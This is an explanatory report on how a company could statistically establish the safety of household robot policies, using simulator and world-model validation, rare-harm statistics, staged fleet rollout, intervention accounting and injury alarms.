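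Tests with dummies can measure how the policy responds. A motor could push a child-sized dummy arm under the robot's arm at speeds and angles taken from home recordings, while sensors record whether the robot stops and how hard it hits the dummy. The dummy has to look enough like a child in the robot's camera images for the policy to recognize it as a person. Otherwise, the measured failure rate may be too high.

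These tests should also vary what the robot is carrying. In an experiment described by Tsai and colleagues, a robot arm holding a container of water stopped in 0.73 seconds, but the water tilted by 22.3 degrees and spilled. When the controller accounted for the liquid's movement, the arm took 0.87 seconds to stop, but the water tilted by only 5.3 degrees and did not spill. A robot that passes the test with an empty cup could therefore still scald someone when carrying hot liquid. Tsai and colleagues suggest testing such stops with water and a padded moving obstacle.

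Tsai and colleagues also suggest paired tests that change only the hazard. In their lamp and pitcher example, the tester would keep both objects in the same place and change only whether the lamp's cord runs through the pitcher's handle. A policy that refuses to move the lamp in both cases hasn't recognized the hazard. They would record a test as a rescue, not a success, if a person has to step in.

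Staged tests can measure force or spillage, but these measurements are not direct evidence about injuries. To estimate an injury rate, a company has to multiply the rate of unsafe actions by the probability that an unsafe action injures someone. If a robot failed to stop for a child once per 200,000 tasks, and 1 in 100 of those failures caused a serious injury, this hazard would cause one serious injury per 20 million tasks, or about 3.3 million hours at six tasks an hour. Nobody can test the chance of injury with a real child, so the 1 in 100 would have to come from hospital data and injury research.

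## Correcting simulator results with real trials

A simulator can test a policy a million times on a child reaching out, without a real child, dummy or robot. The results apply to homes only if the policy acts the same way in simulation as in reality. The difference is called the simulator gap, and a company has to run real trials to measure it. A simulator therefore reduces real testing only if measuring the gap takes fewer real trials than testing the policy directly.

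### Paired trials

In paired evaluation, the company runs the policy in a real scene and in a simulated copy of it, with the same objects in the same places. It does this for n scenes, then runs the policy in a much larger number, N, of simulated scenes that have no real counterpart. If y is the result of a real trial and f the result in simulation, the estimate of the real average is

(average of f over the N simulated scenes) + (average of y − f over the n pairs)

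Suppose the policy acts unsafely in 3% of the simulated scenes, and in the pairs unsafe actions are one percentage point more common in reality than in simulation. The corrected estimate is 4%. Its variance is

Var(f)/N + Var(y − f)/n

Simulated runs cost little, so the company can make N large enough for the first part of the variance to become negligible. The second part shrinks only with more real trials. Real trials alone would give a variance of Var(y)/n, so the simulator helps only if y − f varies less than y does. This requires the simulator to predict which real trials fail. A simulator that has the right overall failure rate but fails in the wrong scenes does not reduce the number of real trials needed.

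Statisticians introduced this method, called prediction-powered inference, in 2023 for problems such as classifying galaxies, where people label a few images and software labels the rest.

### An experiment with toy food

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a robot arm that picks up objects and puts them on a plate or in a box. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and used software to make a 3D model of each from a single photograph. They also matched the simulated gripper, cameras, table and background to the real ones. They scored each trial from 0 for no grasp to 1 for a completed task. A tiny shift in an object's position can change the outcome, so for each real starting position they averaged 20 simulated runs with slightly different positions.

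They tested two policies with 60 pairs each, plus 700 extra simulated objects for one policy and about 2,100 for the other.

| | Average real score | Average score in the simulated copies | Correlation | Variance of real scores | Variance of the differences | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on one object | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
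| π0, the three easier positions | 0.98 | 0.93 | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

*Trials saved are relative to real trials alone, for a 90% confidence interval of the same width.*

For the first policy, the differences varied about half as much as the real scores, which could have made the confidence interval up to 28% narrower. It was only 14% narrower because an interval that is valid for small samples must allow for the full range of possible values, and differences can range from −1 to 1, while scores range only from 0 to 1.

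The last row is the most relevant to safety. π0 almost always succeeded from the three easier positions, and the simulator couldn't predict the few failures, so the simulated results only added noise. A company testing a policy that rarely acts unsafely would have the same problem.

The method assumes that the real scenes are a random sample of the scenes the claim is about, and that the extra simulated scenes come from the same population. For a household robot, the real scenes would have to come from a random sample of homes. Badithela and colleagues couldn't fully meet the second condition even with toy food, because they had to take the extra objects from a separate library of 3D models. π0 scored 0.820 on the simulated copies of the real objects but 0.772 on the library objects. The corrected estimate is therefore 0.772 + (0.825 − 0.820) = 0.777, compared with π0's average of 0.825 in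 the real trials. If the library objects are harder than the real ones, the correction has moved the estimate almost five points in the wrong direction.

### Giving the simulator less weight

A company can also multiply the simulated results by a weight, so that a poor simulator has less influence. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, show that the best weight gives a variance of

(1 − ρ² × N/(N + n)) × Var(y)/n

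where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results. With unlimited simulation, a correlation of 0.9 cuts the variance by 81% and a correlation of 0.5 by 25%.

One test of this correction used recorded drives that a simulator had reconstructed. For the average distance to the nearest vehicle at junctions, the correlation between simulated and real results was 0.995, and 138 pairs of real and simulated drives, together with 781 extra simulated drives, were as informative as 807 real drives. Another test measured how closely a four-legged robot followed a commanded speed. The correlation there was only 0.07, and using the simulator reduced the variance of the estimate by less than 1%.

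A useless simulator doesn't make the estimate worse if the company uses the best weight. But the company has to estimate the weight and the variance from the pairs. Badithela and colleagues found that the resulting intervals can miss the true value more often than they should. Luo and colleagues say their method estimates average performance and may not capture rare, severe outcomes.

Both methods estimate one policy's performance. Snyder and colleagues point out that neither addresses how to compare two. A company comparing its old and new policies would need paired simulated and real trials for each, because the simulator may overstate one policy's performance more than the other's.

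### World models as test environments

Building a physics simulator of a kitchen takes a lot of work, so researchers have started using learned world models instead. A world model is a neural network, usually a video generator, that predicts what a robot's cameras would see after each movement. The policy chooses its next movement from the predicted images, the world model predicts the result, and the two steps repeat until the task ends.

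In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind trained the company's video generator, Veo 2, further on robot recordings and used it to simulate robot policies. They compared its predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight policy versions on five tasks with a two-armed robot. Each simulated episode lasted eight seconds, and people judged whether the robot had succeeded. The model ranked the policies accurately, but its predicted success rates were lower than the real ones.

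They also edited the opening images to add a coloured cloth, soft toys or an unfamiliar object. The model correctly predicted that an unfamiliar object would cause the largest drop in success. The videos showed one reason for the drop. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the policy reached for a banana instead.

For the safety tests, the researchers generated scenes and used an AI model to keep only those with a hazard that the policy could avoid only by combining the image with the instruction. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told "Quick, grab the red block!", and closed a laptop with scissors inside when told to close it. The researchers rebuilt these scenes with real props and saw the same unsafe behaviour. This is good evidence that a world model can find hazards that nobody could safely stage with people. Like other searches for failures, this one doesn't measure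 how often they occur, and the researchers don't report how many predicted accidents failed to happen in reality or how many real ones the world model missed.

Results from several 2026 world models correlate very highly with real results. *RoboWorld* (2026) reproduced the ranking of eight policies on RoboArena, where a network of evaluators runs real trials, with a correlation of 0.989. This took only 100 hours of computing on one graphics processor. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 for six policies with 90 real sessions each. That test was easier because the model received the movements each policy had made in the real sessions, so errors in the generated images couldn't affect the policy's movements.

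### Ranking policies and estimating rates

A high correlation between simulated and real harm rates doesn't mean the simulated rates are right. If a simulator showed exactly half of every policy's real harm rate, the correlation would still be 1.

*ProWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.95 across 12 combinations of policy and task. The line that best fits its results is

predicted success = 0.82 × real success + 10.5 points

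If this line held for very reliable policies, a policy that fails in 1% of real trials would fail in 8.3% of simulated ones, and a policy that fails in 0.1% of real trials would fail in 7.6% of simulated ones. The model would still rank the two correctly, but the first would appear to fail only about 1.1 times as often as the second, instead of ten times as often.

Simulators can also make policies look either worse or better than they are, so a company can't assume that they err on the side of caution. DeepMind's model made policies look worse. In *PrimeSim* (2026), a comparison model underestimated the three best of eight policies by 12 to 18 percentage points despite a correlation of 0.91, although the reference was a physics simulator rather than real trials. But *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) reports that policies did slightly better in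 its model than in reality. Both models in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) also made tasks easier, though that comparison used only five real trials for each task and policy.

Overestimating success is the more dangerous error. It occurs because most robot recordings show successful attempts, so a model trained on them tends to generate successes. *MiraBench* (2026) describes a humanoid robot that failed to lift a milk carton. The world model generated a video of a clean lift, even though its instructions specified that the attempt would fail. Such a model would also leave out dropped knives. Training on failures helps, and it lowered the constant in ProWorld's line from 18.4 to 10.5 points. *DreamTrue* (2026), which addresses the same problem, cut the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 points, measured against a physics simulator. But an error of 7.1 points is still about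 700 times as large as a harm rate of 1 in 10,000.

### What simulators reproduce poorly

*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven world models reproduce how policies fail in a reference simulator. On two-armed tasks, the best model's results had a correlation of 0.60 with the simulator's for success rates, but only 0.05 for the stage of the task at which policies failed. Repeating the runs in the simulator itself gave correlations of 0.94 and 0.90, so chance doesn't explain the much lower correlation for failure stage.

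They also looked for small changes to a scene that made a policy much less reliable. Safety testing depends on finding such changes. In one case, turning a bottle by another 20 degrees cut a policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Four of the seven models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of 20 percentage points. The models underestimated the change in 95.2% of all 420 such comparisons.

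Contact is a weakness of both kinds of simulator. Badithela and colleagues list inaccurate contact physics and friction among the main causes of the gap, along with lighting and textures. Physics simulators also have trouble with liquids and soft objects. DeepMind's world model had trouble with small objects, and in one video a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another. In the survey *Physical AI*, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out that an image can show an object's shape but leave its mass and friction uncertain. A model trained only on video may therefore have little basis for predicting whether a wet plate will slip.

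Errors also build up over time. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) followed generated videos for 40 seconds and found that general-purpose video models often started well, but then the viewpoint drifted and objects changed identity. Some household hazards, such as a pan left on a hot stove, take many minutes to develop, much longer than these videos.

There is much less evidence about human reactions. Choromanski and colleagues say that people are especially hard to represent in physics simulators. In their test with the red block, a gripper touches a hand, but a prop can't show whether a person would have pulled the hand away or a toddler would have grabbed the gripper. To validate a simulated child, a company would need recordings of real children reacting to robots, but it can't ethically provoke the dangerous reactions.

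### When harm is rare

Suppose a policy causes harm in 1 of 10,000 real trials, and the simulator reproduces 90% of these cases. A million trials would include about 100 harmful ones, and the simulator would miss about 10 of them. It also produces false alarms, in which the simulated run ends in harm but the real one doesn't.

| False alarms | Disagreements per million trials | Variance without a weight | Variance with the best weight |
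|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per 100,000 trials | 20 | 20% | 19% |
| 1 per 10,000 trials | 110 | 110% | 57% |
| 1 per 1,000 trials | 1,010 | 1,010% | 93% |

*Variance as a share of what the same number of real trials would give alone, with unlimited simulated runs.*

For rare events, the variance of y − f almost exactly equals the rate at which the simulator and reality disagree, so the effect of the simple correction can be calculated by counting disagreements. With one false alarm per 100,000 trials, the correction reduces the variance fivefold. With one per 10,000, it is slightly worse than ignoring the simulator, even though the simulator agrees with reality in 99.989% of trials. Using the best weight recovers part of the benefit at that rate, but almost none at one false alarm per 1,000 trials.

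With a world model, false alarms can come from the video or from the judge. Ma and colleagues trained an AI judge whose scores on a four-point scale exactly matched people's for 87.8% of more than 5,000 videos. That is good enough to compare world models, but a judge that wrongly reported harm in even 0.1% of videos would leave the company in the situation shown in the last row of the table.

Estimating a rate of 1 in 10,000 with a standard error of 10% of its value takes a million real trials. Even after a fivefold reduction, the company would still need 200,000 pairs. At five minutes each, they would keep one robot busy for about eight working years.

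The company also can't know which row applies without seeing some harm. In 1,000 pairs, there is a 90% chance that neither the real trials nor their copies include any harm. Every difference is then zero, and the variance formula gives the correction a margin of error of zero. A valid bound has to allow for disagreements not yet seen. By the rule of three, after n pairs without a disagreement, the disagreement rate could still be as high as 3/n. With 1,000 pairs, the simulator could be missing 30 harms per 10,000 trials. To claim a harm rate below 1 in 10,000, the company needs about 30,000 pairs without a disagreement, even if no harm occurs in simulation. But 30,000 real trials without harm would support the same claim without a simulator.

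A company can cheaply get pairs of real and simulated trials by rebuilding its fleet's recordings in simulation, much as Luo and colleagues did with driving logs. The limit still applies, because the fleet would have to carry out the 30,000 real trials.

The simulator can save trials when the real rate is closer to the limit, because some harm then shows up in simulation. Suppose the true rate is 1 in 20,000, and a very large number of simulated runs gives the same rate. The company then only has to show that the simulator misses fewer than 1 harm in 20,000 trials. If one miss is allowed, this takes about 95,000 pairs, and a simulator that reproduces 90% of harms would pass 92% of the time. The exact test with real trials alone takes 194,000 trials and passes 82% of the time.

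### Ways to need fewer pairs

A developer's most promising reply is that pairing ordinary trials is wasteful, since nearly all of them are uneventful, and that the simulator should instead be validated separately for each hazard. For the child who reaches under the arm in 1 of 10,000 tasks, 300 staged pairs without a missed failure would limit the simulator's misses from this hazard to about one per million tasks. The developer can then vary the speed and angle of the reach far more in simulation than with a dummy, as long as the staged pairs were a random sample of those variations.

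If the policy never fails in the 300 real runs, though, those runs alone provide as much evidence as the pairs do. The simulator therefore reduces the number of real trials needed mainly for hazards in which the policy sometimes fails. Each hazard also needs its own pairs, because a simulator's accuracy on one hazard is weak evidence of its accuracy on another. When Zhang and colleagues changed the size of an object, a world model called Ctrl-World correctly predicted which version was harder for the policy in 75.8% of cases, but it was right in only 35.9% when they rotated the object.

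Developers can also validate contact physics separately. A force gauge gives a reading in every trial, so they can learn from a few dozen presses, without waiting for an injury, whether simulated forces are typically wrong by 5% or 50%. *Physical Canvas* (2026) describes a world model that predicts touch as well as images, and a developer could compare its predictions with readings from sensors in the gripper. But accurate forces don't guarantee that the simulated robot will behave like the real one. If a simulated pan slips slightly less than a real one, the camera image differs, the policy outputs a different next movement, and the two runs may end differently.

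Physical reasoning can sometimes bound the simulator's error without any paired simulated and real trials. If a separate controller keeps an arm with an effective mass of 4 kg below 0.25 metres per second, the arm has at most 0.125 joules of kinetic energy, whatever the policy does and however poor the simulator is. This limits the energy of a blow, but it doesn't limit the force on a trapped hand if the motors keep pushing, or the harm from spilling hot soup.

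A developer might also argue that its simulator reproduces at least 90% of real harms, so the real rate can be no more than about 11% above the simulated one. That would remove the need for 30,000 pairs, but the developer would need evidence from real harms to support the 90% figure. To show it with 95% confidence, the developer would have to rebuild 29 real accidents in simulation and see harm in all 29.

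In the running example, the old policy causes about 110 minor injuries a year, so the fleet would supply 29 in just over three months, but 29 serious injuries would take about 26 years. All of these accidents would also come from the old policy, and the new policy may cause kinds of accident that the simulator has never been tested on.

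## Releasing robots in stages and monitoring the fleet

If the new policy causes new kinds of accident, the company may not find out until the policy is working in homes. It can limit the harm by releasing the policy in stages, first to a few robots at supervised sites, then in employees' homes, then to selected customers, and finally everywhere. The company moves to the next stage only if the record so far is good enough.

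Aviation works in a similar way. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that a new aircraft type might make only about 1,000 test flights before certification, while the Airbus A320 series had already made over 62 million flights. Nobody could collect enough evidence beforehand to cover an aircraft type's whole service life. The paper argues that regulators initially need confidence only in the few aircraft that will fly in the first six months. Experience from those months then provides evidence for the next six, when the fleet is larger.

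The first stage should be small because the developer may be badly wrong about its own product. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) imagines that 90% of new airliner types have an accident at most once in 10 million flights, while the other 10% have one every 100 flights. A passenger on a new type then faces a risk of about 1 in 1,000 per flight, almost all of it from the chance that the type is one of the bad 10%.

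The same applies to the company in the running example. Suppose it is 90% sure that its new policy causes one serious injury per 2 million hours, but thinks the rate could otherwise be one per 1,000 hours. The average of the two rates, weighted by their probabilities, is about one per 10,000 hours, 200 times the company's goal. After 10,000 hours without a serious injury, the higher rate is almost ruled out, because a policy that dangerous would have a 1 in 22,000 chance of such a record. Strigini also recommends a backup claim in case the main one is wrong. If a force limiter and other safeguards kept even a bad policy to one serious injury per 10,000 hours, the initial average would fall to about one per 100,000.

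Small stages also reduce the harm done before the company can withdraw an unsafe policy. Suppose a policy causes one minor injury every 1,000 robot-hours, and the company needs a week to confirm the reports and withdraw it. In that week, 20 robots working eight hours a day would injure about one more person, while the full fleet of 1,000 would injure about 56.

### How fast the fleet can grow

Suppose the company has completed 10,000 hours without a serious injury and wants to be 90% confident that the next stage will also pass without one. If it began with almost no knowledge of the injury rate, the chance of S more injury-free hours after T is T/(T + S), as shown earlier, so S can be at most one ninth of T. The next stage could last 1,111 hours, and the one after that 1,235. Growing from 10,000 hours to a million would take about 44 stages, and the chance of completing them all without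 a serious injury would be 10,000 divided by a million, or 1%.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, show that a fleet can grow much faster if the developer has good reason to trust the system beforehand. Their method needs one number, the prior probability P that the system has no fault that could cause an accident. It assumes nothing about how dangerous the system is if it does have such a fault. If the accident rate in that case is λ, the probability of S further clean hours after T clean hours is

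[P + (1 − P)e^(−λ(T + S))] / [P + (1 − P)e^(−λT)]

The method uses whichever λ makes this probability lowest. A very high rate would probably have caused an accident already, and a very low one would probably not cause any in the next stage, so the worst case lies in between. If P is 80% and the company has 10,000 clean hours, the worst rate is about one injury per 20,000 hours. A policy with that rate would have a 61% chance of a clean record so far and a 78% chance of injuring someone in the next 30,000 hours. Given the clean record, the chance that the policy is this dangerous is 13%, so the overall chance of an injury in the next stage is about 10%.

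| Prior probability of no fault | Largest next stage | Stages from 10,000 to 1 million hours | Chance of an injury along the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-ignorance | 1/9 of the hours completed | 44 | 99% |
| 67% | the same as the hours completed | 7 | up to 32% |
| 80% | 3 times the hours completed | 4 | up to 19% |
| 86% | 10 times the hours completed | 2 | up to 13% |

*Each stage has a 90% chance of being clean. The stage counts and the last column follow from the formulas above.*

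If the next stage were 100 times as long as the hours already completed, the company would need a prior probability of 89% to reach the 90% confidence it wants. Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that the operating record then adds almost nothing to that confidence.

A growing fleet also uses up these hours faster. Bishop and colleagues describe a two-year pilot with five vehicles. With a prior of 92% and a required confidence of 95%, the pilot supports further operation equal to five times its own, enough for ten more years with the same five vehicles. If the company starts adding ten vehicles a month, the period drops to about ten months. If it adds only three a month for the first year, the period stays above 15 months.

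### Whether the prior is believable

Nobody can credibly claim an 80% chance that a neural network handling pans and knives will never hurt anyone. Bishop and colleagues think such a claim is plausible for simple safety monitors in controlled places, but not for the complex control functions of cars on public roads. For those functions, they allow a very low accident rate instead of zero, if it adds almost nothing to the risk over the period in question.

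In their example, a developer is 80% sure that its car has at most one accident per 100 million km. After a clean month with one test car, the developer can run three cars for a month, and then nine. By then it has 13 clean car-months, which support another 39 car-months, enough to run nine cars for 4.3 months. The approximation holds for about the first million kilometres, over which the accepted accident rate adds only 1% to the risk.

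In the robot example, a policy that exactly met a goal of one serious injury per 2 million hours would add 1 percentage point to the risk after 20,000 hours. Over a million hours, it would have a 39% chance of seriously injuring someone. The company would need a goal of about one serious injury per 100 million hours to use the table up to a million hours.

The method also assumes that the policy and its surroundings stay the same, but each stage of a release usually brings harder conditions. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* calculates how much a clean record in one setting supports a claim about another. In its example, 200 clean scenarios in the new setting give 84.4% confidence on their own, and adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old setting raises this to about 89.9%. But the new setting in that example is easier, with the share of difficult scenarios falling from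 14% to 9%. A robot that moves from a supervised site to a home with a toddler faces a larger share of difficult scenarios, so the company can't assume that the new setting is probably no worse.

### A plan for the new policy

The plan below makes each stage up to three times as long as everything before it, as in the 80% row. Any serious injury stops the release. The limits on minor injuries are set so that a policy that causes them at the old policy's rate would reach the limits by chance in only 1–2% of cases.

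| Stage | Evidence needed to enter | Maximum hours | Minor injuries that stop it | Upper bound on serious injuries, if there are none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised sites, 20 robots | Staged hazard tests and force measurements | 10,000 | 4 | 300 per million hours |
| Employees' homes, 100 robots | A review of every intervention | 30,000 | 8 | 75 per million |
| Selected customers, 400 robots | Injuries below the limit, and homes of every kind recruited | 120,000 | 20 | 19 per million |
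| Wider sale, 1,000 robots | Injuries below the limit in each kind of home | 480,000, then 360,000 after a review | 18 in any block of 100,000 hours | 3.0 per million |

*Bounds count all hours so far equally, although homes and supervised sites differ.*

If the robots run eight hours a day at the supervised sites and three in homes, the plan takes about 18 months. The supervised stage can rule out only very dangerous policies. In employees' homes, the robot faces real kitchens and clutter, but employees know its weaknesses and may avoid them. The selected-customer stage could show that the new policy causes fewer minor injuries. If six or fewer occur in its 120,000 hours, the company can claim with 95% confidence that the rate in homes like these is below the old policy's. A policy with half the old rate would pass this test 61% of the time.

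After a million hours without a serious injury, the company still can't claim that serious injuries have become rarer. The old policy causes one per million hours, and the upper bound on the new policy's rate is three per million.

The rule about serious injuries is also harsh. It has a 39% chance of stopping a policy that meets its goal, and a 63% chance of stopping one no better than the old policy. Bishop and colleagues accept that a single accident destroys the confidence their method has built up, because an accident so early would be a strong warning about a system meant to be extremely safe. They haven't yet extended the method to systems expected to have a few accidents. The company therefore needs a written rule for restarting after an investigation. If it resumes with a modified policy, it should treat the release as a new one unless it can justify carrying over the old hours.

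Monthly updates would cause the same problem about 18 times during the plan. The company could freeze the policy until the plan ends, but that would delay fixes for hazards it has already found.

### Supervised hours and interventions

A supervisor who stops a robot protects people, but also prevents the company from learning what the robot would have done. A robot arm that someone halts as it moves towards a child might have stopped by itself a moment later. A record without injuries at a supervised site is therefore evidence about the policy and the supervisor together. If supervisors prevent nine out of ten injuries, the injury rate will rise tenfold when they leave.

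Suppose supervisors intervene 40 times in 10,000 hours, and nobody gets hurt.

| How the company treats the 40 interventions | Injuries counted | Upper bound per 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores them | 0 | 3.0 |
| Counts those that reviewers think would have injured someone | 4 | 9.2 |
| Counts every one as a possible injury | 40 | 52 |

Ignoring the 40 interventions may make the policy look safer than it is. Counting them all as unsafe actions avoids having to judge what would have happened without them, but no useful policy would pass. The middle option is to count only the interventions that reviewers think prevented an unsafe action, so the result depends on how well the reviewers judge.

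The company can also rebuild the scene of each intervention in a simulator and run the policy 100 times from just before the supervisor stepped in, because the policy's movements may be partly random. The share of runs that end in an injury is an estimate of the probability that the intervention prevented one. If 30 interventions have a probability of 1%, eight have 10% and two have 50%, the supervisors probably prevented about 2.1 injuries. But the simulator may model the contact incorrectly, and the company has to guess what the child would have done next. For the most serious cases, the company could repeat the scene in a laboratory with a dummy and check whether the simulated result was right.

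Supervision can also prevent a company from collecting data on a hazard. According to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* (2026), 1X's NEO will have cooking completely blocked at first. This is a sensible precaution, but no number of hours spent folding laundry will show how often the robot would burn someone while cooking. When a company unlocks cooking, it should return to the supervised stage for that activity.

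### Fleet alarms

After wider sale, the company needs a rule for deciding when a cluster of injuries is more than bad luck. At one minor injury per 10,000 hours, the chance of four or more in a given block of 10,000 hours is

1 − e^(−1) × (1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/6) = 1.9%

Four injuries in one block are therefore a good reason to pause and investigate, but they don't prove that the policy has become more dangerous. The fleet completes about 110 blocks a year, so even at the normal injury rate it would have about two false alarms a year. If the company raised the alarm after four injuries in any 10,000-hour period, whenever it started, it would have about five.

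The short alarm is good at catching large increases but poor at catching small ones, so the company should also use a longer block.

| True rate, minor injuries per 10,000 hours | Chance of 4 or more in 10,000 hours (3 days) | Chance of 18 or more in 100,000 hours (33 days) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| 2 | 14% | 70% |
| 5 | 73% | almost 100% |
| 10 | 99% | almost 100% |

An alarm is useful only if the company learns of injuries quickly and can act on them. The robots should keep a copy of the previous policy so that the company can switch back within hours. Customers also need an easy way to report injuries that the sensors miss, such as a burn from a cup that the robot filled an hour earlier.

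These alarms can miss a rise in serious injuries if burns replace bumps, as in the earlier example. Separate alarms for burns and other dangerous kinds of injury would help, but each one added means more false alarms.

### What today's fleets could show

Published operating hours for humanoid robots are still low. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (2026) describes a pilot at BMW's plant in South Carolina, where a robot made by the company Figure moved more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours. BMW had added safety barriers and partitions. Agility Robotics' *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work* (2026) reports more than 65,000 operating hours for the company's robots. Agility's Digit robots have moved over 100,000 plastic containers at a warehouse in Georgia, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility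 joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026).

The number of robots at work is less certain. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) cites an estimate by Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, that buyers installed about 20,000 humanoids in 2025 but only a few thousand are actually working. He said people bought most of the others for entertainment.

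The table shows what these hours could prove if nobody had been injured. The last row assumes 2,000 robots, each working one eight-hour shift on 250 days a year.

| Record | Hours | Upper bound, injuries per million hours |
|---|---|---|
| BMW pilot | 1,250 | 2,400 |
| Agility's reported total | 65,000 | 46 |
| 2,000 humanoids for a year | 4 million | 0.75 |

American warehouse workers have about 25 recordable injuries per million hours, so even 65,000 hours without an injury couldn't show that Agility's robots injure people less often than that. Those hours also come from robots that Agility hadn't designed to work near people without barriers. Digit 5 is its first robot intended for that, so Agility doesn't yet have a safety record for robots working that way.

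The 4 million hours would be enough for a claim about serious injuries if every robot ran the same policy in similar places, but the robots come from many companies, and some follow scripts or have human operators. If 20 companies each had a twentieth of the hours, the bound for each would be 15 per million hours. Nexithon Technologies also reports that a single related party has ordered 1,000 robots from Agility, due to ship from 2027. If they all ran the same policy for one shift a day, they would complete 3 million hours in about 18 months.

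Evidence from homes is scarcer. 1X planned its first American deliveries for 2026. In September 2026, Figure published results from tests in 30 homes that were new to its robot, using a fixed version of its software for each task. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* (2026) reports that the robot completed 56% of its trials and that these are the company's own figures, without independent review. Even if the robot had acted safely in every home, up to 9.5% of similar homes could still contain something that makes it act unsafely.

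Companies already have to report some accidents and product defects. In the United States, makers of consumer products must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of learning of a defect that could create a substantial hazard. US employers must report a worker's death within eight hours, and a hospital admission or amputation within 24. Manufacturers in the European Union must report accidents with consumer products that kill someone or seriously affect their health. But these rules don't require companies to report operating hours, so regulators can't calculate an accident rate from the reports. A litigator writing on Mondaq argues that the United States has no coherent framework for humanoid robots in homes.

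Safety standards are also unfinished. Agility says it is helping to write ISO 25785-1, which it describes as the first international safety standard for humanoids, and an American technical report, R15.108. R15.108 covers industrial robots that have to balance actively, so it won't specify what a robot must do around a toddler. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expects humanoids to start working outside safety cages within 18 months and says the standards for this are far from ready.

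### The case for releasing early

Delaying release allows avoidable harm if the new robots are safer than what they replace. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *The Enemy of Good*, compared two policies for self-driving cars. One allowed the cars on the road when they were 10% safer than the average human driver, and the other only when they were 75% or 90% safer. According to the results quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*, early release saved more lives in the short term under nearly all the conditions they modelled, and in the long term under all of them. The difference over 30 years could reach hundreds of thousands of lives.

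The argument is strong for cars because human driving already kills so many people. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* cites 35,200 American road deaths in one year. If cars that were 10% safer did a fifth of that driving, about 700 fewer people would die each year. Kalra and Groves's early-release policy still requires evidence that the cars really are 10% safer, though, and an improvement that small is one of the hardest to demonstrate.

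For a household robot, the answer depends on what it replaces. In the running example, the old policy is already injuring people. If the new policy halves the injury rates, each month of delay across the fleet would cause about five avoidable minor injuries. The plan above keeps most robots on the old policy for almost nine months before wider sale. Those robots would run for a combined total of about 640,000 hours in that time, causing about 32 avoidable minor injuries and 0.3 serious ones.

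If the company instead gave the new policy to all 1,000 robots immediately, and the policy had a fault that seriously injured someone every 10,000 hours, the first serious injury would come after about three days on average. If the company took a week to respond, about two more would follow. At a supervised site, the same fault would probably cause only one. On these figures, the slow plan prevents more serious injuries than it causes only if the chance of such a fault is at least about one in seven. A company with strong evidence from staged tests should therefore move an update through the stages faster than this plan does, particularly if the old policy is dangerous.

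This reasoning doesn't apply to a company's first robot. Before it arrives, people fold their own towels or pay someone to do it, and few of them get hurt. If they wait another year, they lose mainly time and convenience. At the new policy's claimed rates, a household using the robot for three hours a day could expect a minor injury about once in 18 years and a serious one about once in 1,800 years. Many adults would accept that risk in exchange for a thousand hours of housework a year, but they can make that choice only if the company tells them how uncertain the figures are.

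Deciding when to release a robot is hardest in care. A robot that helps frail people get out of bed could prevent falls, or let some of them stay at home who would otherwise have to move, so delaying its release could harm their health. A 2025 review of 41 studies, described by Market Business News, found that robots had benefits for older people's depression and quality of life, but also found concerns about safety. Frail people are the easiest to injure, and a fleet used mostly by healthy early buyers provides little evidence about them. The people who would benefit most from early release may therefore be those whose risk the company knows least about. A separate trial with carers present would give frail people access to the robot while the company collects that evidence.

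Consent is also different on the road and at home. Pedestrians don't agree to share a street with driverless cars, but they benefit if the cars hit fewer people than human drivers do. In a home, the buyer benefits from the robot's housework, while a visiting child may bear part of the risk. Mondaq raises this problem for privacy, since guests never agreed to the robot's cameras. Guests haven't agreed to the risk of being hurt by its arms either. 1X's founder, Bernt Børnich, speaks of a social contract in which early buyers provide data from their homes to improve the robot, although SMARTmania reports that sharing data is optional. A buyer who accepts such a contract can't consent on behalf of a neighbour's child.

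If a company leaves families with toddlers out of the early stages for this reason but later sells to them anyway, the wider sale becomes the first test with toddlers, and the parents may not know this. The company could instead recruit some of these families for the selected-customer stage, explain the risk clearly, and require an adult in the room whenever the robot works. This would give parents an informed choice and limit the number of children exposed before the company has any evidence.
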